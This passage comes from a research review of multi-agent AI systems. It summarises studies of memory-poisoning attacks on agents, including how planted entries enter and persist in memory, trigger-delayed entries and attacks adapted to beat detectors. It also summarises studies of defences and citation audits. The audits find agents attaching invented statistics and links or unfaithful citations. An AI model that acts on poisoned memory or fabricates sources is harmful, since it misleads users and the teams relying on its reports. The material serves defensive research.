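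Even with that change, the newer entry would take precedence. This works for facts that can change, such as which region a server is in, but a fact from last year's filing does not change, and the latest reading of it is not necessarily the best. If someone corrected the note to 4% and the search agent then misread the table again, the service would mark the correct figure as outdated.

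## Attack tests on agent memory

An attacker can choose a false entry's wording, timing and number of copies, so a check that stops accidental errors may miss a planted entry. Researchers measure this by planting false entries and counting how many reach the memory store, how many the agent later acts on, and how many a defence stops.

### How planted entries get in and stay

An attacker usually needs no access to the memory itself. Agents read web pages, documents, emails, tool results and messages from other agents, and any of these can contain a false statement that an agent then saves. Where all users share one memory, an ordinary user can also plant an entry through their own queries. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which an agent comes to write such an entry:

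- The text tells the agent to save something, and it complies.
- The agent has standing instructions to keep whatever seems useful, and the false statement seems useful.
- The software condenses a long session into a summary for memory, and the false statement survives.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes a step from the attacker.

The planted entry stays in the memory store after the session ends. In later sessions it enters the prompt as prior knowledge, usually with no reliable record of its origin, so the attacker needs only one successful write. A false procedure can become more entrenched with use, because some agents treat every run without an error as confirmation. In the running example, the analyst could retrieve a planted 14% figure months later, after the source web page is gone.

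### An early attack and its re-test

The first well-known attack on agent memory, AgentPoison (2024), succeeded at least 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the memory store poisoned, according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026). AgentPoison assumed that the attacker had direct access to the store, but MINJA, which Dong and colleagues published in 2025, needed only ordinary queries. They reported that over 95% of MINJA's entries got into memory and that over 70% of attacks changed the agent's answer on most datasets.

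These tests used stores with few genuine entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on agents that answer questions about hospital records. The planted entries were meant to make the agent return one patient's data as another's. The researchers tried 50 versions of the attack, first on an empty store and then on one with six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the wrong patient's data.

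| Model | Empty store, up to 3 entries retrieved | Six genuine entries, 3 retrieved | 5 retrieved | 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 7% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The genuine entries helped partly by outranking the planted ones in retrieval. The store ranked entries by how few characters differed from the question, and planted entries matched less well because they also named a second patient. Retrieving more entries brought the planted ones back into the prompt. With ten retrieved, GPT-4o-mini's prompt always contained planted text because the store held only about ten entries. The attack still worked less often than on an empty store, so correct examples in the prompt also seem to help.

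The test covers one pair of patients and one question. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect real stores with millions of records to be even safer. But much of the protection came from genuine entries about the same patient, and a large store may have none for a new patient.

### Ten agents and three kinds of attack

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, on 1,227 cases. Each agent did every task once with clean memory and once after an attack. The "behavioral corruption rate" is the share of attacked runs in which the agent's response matches the result the attacker wanted. An entry that is stored but doesn't change the agent's behaviour does not count.

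Without a defence, the rate ranged from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for GPT-5, although the same agents did 91% to 97% of the tasks correctly with clean memory. The attacks have three levels of difficulty for a defender, with these average corruption rates:

- **Level 1:** a single entry that is harmful on its face (45%).
- **Level 2:** several entries that each look plausible but mislead in combination (52%).
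- **Level 3:** an entry that has no effect until a particular kind of task comes up (77%).

Level 2 is only slightly above level 1 because the attack often fails unless the store returns all the pieces together.

Corruption was higher when the false entry came from another agent or a tool result than when it came from a user. The first two are the channels a team of agents relies on. Stores that kept text verbatim were the most vulnerable, and those that broke it into separate facts were the least.

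Gao and colleagues also reran the task after removing the planted entries from what the agent retrieved. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, depending on the level. This is good evidence that rollback works if the team knows which entries to remove. The rerun tests only the agent's next response, though. Any emails the agent had already sent, and any entries it had derived from the planted ones, would remain.

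### Different definitions of success

Three other studies trace false entries from untrusted input into memory, but each measures success differently. Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases with the same model. Their "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the false instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is stored in memory. They measure its influence on the next session separately, and only for entries that were stored.

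In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent disguised emails and calendar invitations to five kinds of office assistant. They measured how often the false content got into memory and how often the assistant acted on it when the user later made the request the attacker had expected.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems in long series of tasks, with one poisoned tool result near the start. Its main measure, "behavioral reach", is the share of series in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. The measure excludes the session in which the poisoned result arrived, because the agent could have acted on it there without using memory.

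| Test | False entry stored | Later effect | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | next session reflects the entry | 17% of stored entries |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | 67% | next session reflects the entry | 65% of stored entries |
| Torres and colleagues | 98% | agent acts on the entry after the expected request | 60% |
| Yang and colleagues, tasks in one domain | 61% to 99% | attacker's aim achieved in at least one later session | 15% to 46% of series |

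The success rates that Dash and colleagues report therefore don't measure how often attacks cause harm. Multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later influence for each type of attack, then averaging across the types, gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The gap is largely because HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

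Behavioral reach can also look more alarming than the rate per task, because an entry has many chances to affect behavior over a long series. With the A-MEM memory system, the attacker achieved their aim at least once in 46% of series but in only 21% of later tasks.

Yang and colleagues then let another model refine the poisoned text, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. Reach rose to between 30% and 71%, so an attack adapted to the memory system can do much better than a fixed one. The study tested no defences.

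A long genuine history again reduced the effect. When the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the attacker achieved their aim in at most 5% of later tasks. One system, Letta, showed no later effects, although it had stored the false entry in 96% of runs. Another, Memora, was still affected at least once in 45% of series.

The effect of a planted entry also depends on its relevance to the later task. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted entries altered an agent's replies in 41% to 74% of tests when the later query was close to the entry's subject, but in at most 1% when it was distant. They altered actions such as tool calls in 3% to 66% of tests with close queries and 0% to 5% with distant ones. An average over all queries would therefore depend heavily on which queries the researchers chose.

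### Safety and usefulness

An agent that ignores its memory is immune to poisoned entries, but it also loses the useful ones. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested this with agents that may skip a safety step if their memory contains a good reason. Ignoring memory reduced the attack success rate from about 100% to 0%, but the agents could no longer skip the step even when they had a legitimate reason.

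A defence can also remove useful memory while adding little safety. One filter that Gao and colleagues tested removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. In its standard form, the filter reduced the share of clean tasks done correctly from 94% to 61% but lowered the corruption rate only from 63% to 59%.

### Trust scores

A trust score is a number the software uses to decide whether to store or retrieve an entry. In Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' version, the score starts from a model's assessment of the agent's output. The software then adjusts it for dangerous code, phrases typical of attacks, and agreement with the known answer. Scores decline with age, and the software ignores entries below a threshold. Comparing outputs with known answers makes the test easier than real use, where no answer key is available.

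Even so, the results differed sharply between the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate entries, which left the agent with no memory. Only two of the 101 attack queries were among the 23, so most of the rejected entries were apparently genuine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence rejected 69 of 151 candidates and stored the other 82, of which 54 were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so a stricter threshold could not have removed the poisoned entries without also removing the genuine ones. The published figures do not divide the 69 rejected entries into poisoned and genuine ones, so they give neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate.

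The attacks in this test did not adapt to the scoring, but an attacker could. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that a false statement can earn a high score by sounding confident. It proposes using the lower of two scores, one for the content and one for the source:

trust = min(source trust, content trust)

The software keeps the source score with an entry when an agent summarises it or passes it on. If the search agent in the running example copied the 14% figure from an unknown website, the software would trust its note no more than that site, however confident the wording. The attacker would have to get the claim into a source that the team trusts.

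### Comparison with related memories

A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and flags any entry whose reasoning departs from the consensus. It stores the errors it detects separately as lessons for later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops over 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. The survey credits the method to the wrong researchers, so these second-hand figures need some caution.

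Tests with other attacks are less favourable. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* tested a detector modelled on A-MemGuard and two similar methods. The detector drops entries that look unusual beside the agent's ordinary notes, so the attackers forged records of reasoning that resembled the agent's own. The basic attack still succeeded 78% of the time and reworded versions 85% on two GPT models. With its threshold set to preserve legitimate work, the detector flagged only six of 24 attack variants. These figures are for an imitation of A-MemGuard, and the paper proposes a rival defence.

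An attacker can also change the consensus itself. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works when an attacker adds few entries but fails when forged entries become the majority. The majority gate failed for the same reason in stores filled with honest errors. Torres and colleagues add that A-MemGuard does not suit a memory of plain facts, such as a note that revenue grew 14%, because it has no lines of reasoning to compare.

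### Filters before writing and reading

A filter can check text before the agent reads it, an entry before it enters the store, or an entry when the agent retrieves it. Dash and colleagues tested four filters of the first kind, all originally designed to detect hidden commands in an agent's input. The last two columns separate attacks that contain recognisable commands or repetition from those that look like ordinary facts or records of past work.

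| Filter | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Caught, obvious attacks | Caught, subtle attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |

DataFilter flagged genuine text more often than attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its catch rate on subtle attacks to 47%, but also raised its false-alarm rate to 5%. In a test by Torres and colleagues, PromptArmor caught 85% of attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as descriptions or polite requests.

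Gao and colleagues compared defences that act when an entry enters or leaves the store. Their "sanitisation" defence is based on Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' trust scores. The table gives the remaining corruption rate at each attack level and the share of clean tasks done correctly.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
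| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
| Language model as judge before writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
| Sanitisation | 8% | 30% | 37% | 93% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41% | 20% | 54% | 94% |
| Ranking by source reliability when reading | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94% |
| Combination of defences | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |

Sanitisation left 8% corruption at level 1 and 37% at level 3, but part of this difference arises because level 3 attacks succeed more often even without a defence. Relative to no defence, sanitisation prevented 82% of the corruption at level 1, 42% at level 2 and 52% at level 3, so it was least effective against level 2 attacks, which are spread over several entries.

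A check before writing to memory has little evidence to use at levels 2 and 3, because each piece of a level 2 attack looks harmless alone and a level 3 entry becomes harmful only during a later task. Ranking by source reliability hardly helped against single entries but was the best individual defence at level 2, where keeping one piece out of the prompt can be enough to stop the attack. A combination does better than any one defence because their strengths differ by attack type.

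The small loss on clean tasks is encouraging but may understate the damage, since the tests detect a lost entry only when a task needs it. Gao and colleagues fixed their cases in advance, so although Levels 2 and 3 exploit general weaknesses of write filters, no attacker revised an entry after a particular defence had rejected it.

Torres and colleagues used one filter before the agent writes an entry to memory and another before it reads one. In the strictest version, a model scores each candidate entry on seven points, including its source, its potential for harm and whether it contains instructions. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. When the agent retrieves an entry, the read filter removes it if it is irrelevant, contradicts trusted information or contains unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. This filter also removes instructions unless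 they come from a trusted source.

The strict write policy reduced the share of false entries stored from about 98% to 15% with three of the four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, which scored entries poorly, the policy still admitted 77%. With the read screen added, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with the other three models and 20% with Llama. A-MAC, the gate that scores entries partly on usefulness and novelty, admitted 84% of the false entries, which supports Zhang and Li's objection to such criteria.

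In the one assistant that the paper discusses in detail, the defence modestly reduced the answers' similarity to the reference answers, by about 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama, the policy also blocked many legitimate entries. Torres and colleagues state that their attackers did not know about the defence, and that an adaptive attacker might get around both the checklist and the screen.

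### Permissions based on provenance

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, use provenance records to decide what an agent may do with an entry. The software applies three steps:

1. **Permission.** It removes entries that the agent may not read. A derived entry is normally open only to agents that may read everything it came from.
2. **Path trust.** It multiplies each remaining entry's similarity to the query by a trust value and returns the five best.
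3. **Action gate.** When the agent proposes an action, the software re-examines the entries behind it. It can allow the action, block it, remove some content, require another check or ask the user.

The trust value is a product of six factors, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

ρ = S × I × F × P × V × A

S is the lowest trust among the original sources. I starts at 1 and falls to 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned. Private and revoked ancestors lower it similarly. F falls slightly each time an agent rewrites the content. P is 1 if the agent may read the entry and 0 otherwise. V is a bonus for highly trusted ancestors, and A is the writer's reliability, normally 0.95.

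Suppose the analyst wants to use a note from a rival's website, and the website has a source trust of 0.3 and the label "untrusted". With F at 0.97 and no bonus, ρ is 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.07. The gate requires a ρ of 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. It also blocks any high-risk action that relies on an entry with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, whatever the score.

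The test had 2,700 synthetic tasks, 450 of them with poisoned memory. None of the attacks succeeded against the system, while 31% succeeded against an ordinary shared store. Of the 1,740 tasks that called for intervention, the system caught about 98% and wrongly allowed 41. It also stopped about 10% of the 960 tasks it should have allowed. The defence may not be the cause, because the ordinary store allowed slightly fewer clean tasks (88.78%, compared with 90.22% for the system). Only 72.70% of the system's decisions were exactly right. In another 22% of tasks it intervened safely but in the wrong way, which can also lose useful work, for example by blocking an action when removing one passage would have been enough.

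These results come from a single run with simulated actions. More importantly, the benchmark supplied the labels for sources and risks, so the system did not have to recognise a poisoned source. The tests also included no adaptive attacks designed to obtain a trusted label.

### Why a label needs a rule

Wang, Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones stopped the attacks:

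| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 90% |
| Without path trust | 0% | 89% |
| Without the action gate | 35% | 90% |
| Without any of the provenance system | 29% | 89% |
| Separate baseline: rules that read only an entry's own label | 36% | 88% |

Without the gate, the software still had correct labels and ranked suspect entries lower, but attacks succeeded at least as often as with no provenance system. A low-ranked entry can still be among the five the agent receives, and nothing then stops the agent from acting on it. Xie and colleagues' safeguard also gave almost no protection once they removed its blocking step.

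The last row shows that the rule also has to trace an entry back to its original sources. If one agent summarises a poisoned document, the summary is a new entry whose label carries no warning, so a rule that reads only that label will accept it.

Signatures, too, can correctly identify who wrote an entry without stopping an attack. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* tested a rule that kept only entries with a valid signature from an authorised writer, and attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. An agent that an attacker has deceived is still an authorised writer, so the entries it writes have valid signatures.

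Removing the permission filter raised the share of exact decisions from 72.70% to 78.63%, because the agents had more information, and the gate still stopped nearly all attacks. But every observed attempt to read a forbidden entry succeeded, which a team measuring only task results would have missed.

A rule can use only the information recorded in the label. Suppose the search agent misreads a genuine filing whose source trust is 0.9. No ancestor is suspect and ρ is about 0.83, so the gate would let the writer use the 14% figure in an answer or an ordinary action.

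## Audits of citations in finished reports

Under a citation requirement, an agent must attach a source to every statement that needs one, so that a reader can find the statement in that source.

An audit of a finished report has to keep four questions apart:

- Does the cited source exist?
- Does it support the sentence?
- Does every sentence that needs a source have one?
- Is the source reliable?

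*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, points out that a list of citations often shows only that the cited sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, and most later audits adapt its two citation measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C, let φ(text, s) be 1 if the text supports s and 0 otherwise.

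- The recall of s is 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1.
- The precision of a citation c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and either φ(c, s) = 1 or φ(C without c, s) = 0.

The last condition gives credit to a passage that supplies only part of the support, provided that the other passages are not enough without it. Suppose the writer's report in the running example has five sentences:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Recall | Precision of each citation |
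|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 14%. | the filing, which has 4% | 0 | 0 |
| The company dates from 1987. | the filing, which gives the year; a brochure, which does not | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| It has 900 employees and two factories. | a staff report on the employees; a planning notice on the factories | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Its largest rival closed in March. | none | 0 | none |
| Customers prefer its products. | an anonymous blog post that makes this claim | 1 | 1 |

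Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. Neither measure shows whether a claim is true or a source is reliable. The sentence about the rival may be true, and the citation to the blog post receives full credit. The result also depends on what the auditor accepts as a source. If the writer cited the team's notes for the growth figure and the auditor accepted them, recall would rise to 80% and precision to 83%, even though the report would contain the same false figure.

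ALCE used an entailment model to compute φ. On questions that call for long explanations, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes how later researchers replaced the entailment model with a language model and scored single claims instead of whole sentences. A high score does not guarantee a useful answer, since a system can score almost perfectly by copying and citing the first passage it retrieves.

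### Audits of research agents

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on questions from a set of 130. For each page cited in a sentence, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgements. The table gives some of the results.

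| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and sees pages on the right topic would therefore learn little about whether those pages support the report's claims. Newer models were not always better, as the two versions of Claude Opus show.

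The scoring method probably makes support look rarer than it is. The judge checked one source at a time, so the sentence about employees and factories would fail twice, even though its two sources together support it. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the writer had not meant it to cover. A sentence that failed may still be true, because the judge also failed sentences whose facts were merely absent from the page.

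Onweller and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls an agent could make. As the number rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. However, the experiment did not hold the claims constant, and an agent that searches more may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support.

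*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audits three open-source systems that divide research among several agents, using 20 research tasks and GPT-5 mini to judge the sentences. The paper defines a hallucination as a sentence that the writing agent's own inputs do not support. Other errors concern missing or incomplete citations.

| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that are hallucinations |
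|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

The two lowest scores have different causes. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small open model, often attached an invented statistic to a real page. MS-Agent's errors were mostly in the citations themselves. Its final reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the original documents, as the writer does in the running example.

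Agents that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In AI-Q, the agent that combined all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62%. Yet Hirsch and colleagues attribute 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the lead agent. Their procedure starts with the agent that wrote the final text and stops at the first error it finds, so it attributes the error to the lead agent even if an earlier agent also made a mistake.

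Two remedies were tested on AI-Q with 50 tasks. One gave the lead agent extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. The rise in precision from 88% to 94% with the extracts is more convincing.

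Commercial products also vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. In August 2025, the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep-research mode, 54% for Gemini's, 75% for You.com's, 90% for Copilot's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have biased the results towards its own reports, although it rated 59% of statements in GPT-5's ordinary search mode as unsupported.

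Some of these numbers look unreliable. Three different measures for GPT-5's deep-research mode are exactly 87.5%. Perplexity's citations were reportedly accurate 58% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost none of its statements were supported. The auditors could not open about 15% of the pages, and a statement whose only support was on one of those pages would count as unsupported.

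An earlier test called SourceCheckup examined medical answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in this test, working links did not guarantee full support for the answers, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

### Automatic judges compared with people

Nearly all these rates come from a language model's verdicts, so they also contain the judge's mistakes. Comparisons with human labels show moderate to substantial agreement:

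| Audit | Result of the comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Gao, Yen and colleagues | 85.1% of recall labels and 77.6% of precision labels correct |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | correlation of 0.62 on 100 judgements of support |
| Hirsch and colleagues | same label for 76% of 50 sentences, with six labels to choose from |

If two judges each answer "supported" half the time, a correlation of 0.62 means they agree on 81% of cases. Two human annotators in the study by Hirsch and colleagues also disagreed at times, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic method scored 0.62 on that scale against the final human labels. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but do not report how often it agreed with them.

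A judge's mistakes may not cancel out. If 20% of a report's sentences are unsupported, and the judge flags 80% of those and 15% of the supported ones, it will flag 28% of all the sentences. Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the percentages themselves, but only if the judge has the same error rates for each system.

Listing more sources also makes an unsupported statement more likely to pass, because *DeepTRACE* counts a statement as unsupported only if the judge rejects every listed source. If the judge had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each source, independently of the others, an unsupported statement in a report with 18 sources would pass 60% of the time. The real error rate was probably lower, because You.com's reports listed 57 sources on average and the judge still found most of their statements unsupported.

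### Dead and invented links

Checking whether a web address works is much simpler, but a dead link may be invented or may have once led to a real page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish the two. They classified a link as invented if it failed and the archive had no copy of the page from any date.

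Rao and colleagues checked about 23,000 links from ten systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research agent had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a smaller share than several models that ran a single search. The researchers call their invention rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors as failures. But they would count a real page as invented if it had never been archived, which pushes the estimate up.

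Dead links are also easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool to test their own links and had them replace those that failed. The share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. GPT-5 nano, a small model, benefited less because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool tests only whether an address works, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that does not support the sentence.

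### Invented references in research papers

Researchers can count invented references in scientific papers because databases list most published work. But a real title may be missing from the databases if it belongs to a book, a report or a foreign-language journal, or may seem to be missing if the software misread it.

The smaller counts rely on people to exclude such cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, used cautious manual checks to reduce 464 automatically flagged references to 30 confirmed inventions in 14 papers. The other flags were wrong or unproven. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) used title matching followed by manual searches to check 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences and found almost 300 with at least one invented reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) used data from the company GPTZero, whose software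 scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero's staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of the total. Three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 papers.

The counts also use different definitions of a hallucinated citation. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) explains that a model may invent a whole paper or cite a real one with false details. *Testing Our Foundations* includes a real title with an entirely false list of authors. Audits that check only whether a title exists would not count it.

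Two much larger audits rely on software. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes one that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. They took references from 2.5 million biomedical papers and looked up each reference's identifier. If the record's title differed from the one in the reference, they applied filters to remove false alarms and then searched four databases. They counted the reference as fabricated only if none of the databases had the title, and treated a wrong identifier for a real paper as an ordinary error.

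The audit's system flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91%, so about 360 of the flagged references may be real.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead estimated a total without deciding which individual references were invented. They examined 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, in four steps:

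1. They searched two databases for each title, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed items that were not academic works, and the software extracted the remaining titles again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked up those titles in Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share from before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase as invented.

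The estimate for 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming the trends up to August continued. In August, the share of invented references was between 0.2% and 0.4% in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, a server for the social sciences. The subtraction removes ordinary errors only if their rate has stayed the same. If authors now cite more material that the databases don't cover, the method will count some of it as invented.

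The two audits' results differ greatly, even for biomedical papers. The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 cases in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit starts from identifiers, so it misses invented references that have none. The *Lancet* count is better evidence about individual references. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues covers more of the problem but depends on the baseline.

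Human review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

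### Citations attached afterwards

An agent can choose citations as it writes, or a separate agent can look for sources once the text is finished, as in Anthropic's research system. The separate agent may find a page that supports a sentence but that the writer never used.

In ALCE's simplest version of adding citations after writing, ChatGPT answered from memory and the software then cited the passage most similar to each sentence. On one set of questions, citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model was given the passages and cited them as it wrote. The answers were almost equally correct. A better search can narrow the gap in recall. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) found that citing afterwards covered more statements with competitive correctness, while citing during writing favoured precision.

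A correct citation can still misrepresent how the sentence came about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source both supports the sentence and helped produce it. By this definition, a citation that another agent adds later is unfaithful unless it happens to point to the source the writer used. Citing while writing does not guarantee faithfulness either, because a model may answer from memory and then pick a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues report that this happened with up to 57% of citations.

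Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and an added control. The model answered a question from five passages. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

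The citation moved in this way for 13% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a set based on web pages. Three agents trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did about as badly as the model they started from. The control matters because another version of the test produced apparent rates of 79% to 90%. In that version, the model had already cited the altered passage for a different sentence, and it cited the passage again every time even without the added words.

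These percentages show how easily matching words can prompt a citation. They do not measure the share of unfaithful citations, because a citation that stays in place may also have been added as an afterthought.

A correct citation, even an unfaithful one, is enough for a reader who only wants to verify a sentence, but rollback requires the source the sentence came from. Suppose the writer takes the 14% figure from the notes, and a citation agent later finds an old press release that reports 14% growth for a different year. If the agent overlooks the year and cites the press release, the sentence looks well supported. But when someone corrects the note, a search for sentences that cite it will miss this one.

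### Several citations with one origin

Suppose a news agency misreports a company's growth as 14% and two websites reprint the story. If one search agent cites the first site and another cites the second, the lead agent receives the same figure with two different addresses. The citations look independent, but both depend on the agency's mistake. The same problem occurs when two agents cite the same entry in shared memory.

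Citation recall and precision would both be 100% here, because both pages exist and each supports the sentence. ALCE does not penalise redundant citations, since people often cite several sources for an important claim. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

The closest these audits come to checking whether sources share an origin is "source necessity" in *DeepTRACE*, the share of a report's listed sources that are needed to support all of its supported statements. It was 87.5% for GPT-5's deep-research mode and 5.5% for Perplexity's. If three pages support one sentence and nothing else, only one is necessary, so the score is one third. The score would be the same if three reporters had each read the filing themselves, so it measures redundancy but can't identify a common origin.

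To count origins, an agent has to trace each page's figure to its source and record that source with the citation. In the example, both figures would come from the agency, so the lead agent would count one source instead of two. This works only if the pages cite their source or contain other evidence of it, such as identical wording.

When Zhao and colleagues check citations in Google Scholar, they accept a cited work as real even if its title has no matching record, as long as several papers cite it. This rule avoids rejecting obscure but genuine works. But if one paper contains an invented reference and others copy it, their citations will count as evidence that the work exists.

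## Studies of tracing a failure through the logs

In their audit of research agents, Hirsch and colleagues worked backwards from the final report to assign each faulty sentence to an agent. Debugging a team of agents requires similar work with its traces, and the result depends on the rule for assigning blame as well as the reader's skill. Several groups have collected failed runs, had people mark the errors, and measured how often language models find them.

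### Which step is responsible

A common definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who compiled a collection of failed runs called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. Then

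step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

The steps before t stay the same, and the later steps change to fit the correction. If several steps are decisive, the earliest is the responsible step, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent.

In the running example, more than one step can qualify:

| Step | What happened | Would correcting this step save the report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search agent opens the filing | there is no mistake to correct |
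| 2 | The search agent saves "revenue grew 14%" | yes |
| 3 | The analyst forecasts $148 million | only if the writer then drops the 14% as well |
| 4 | The writer reports both figures | yes, if the writer rereads the filing |

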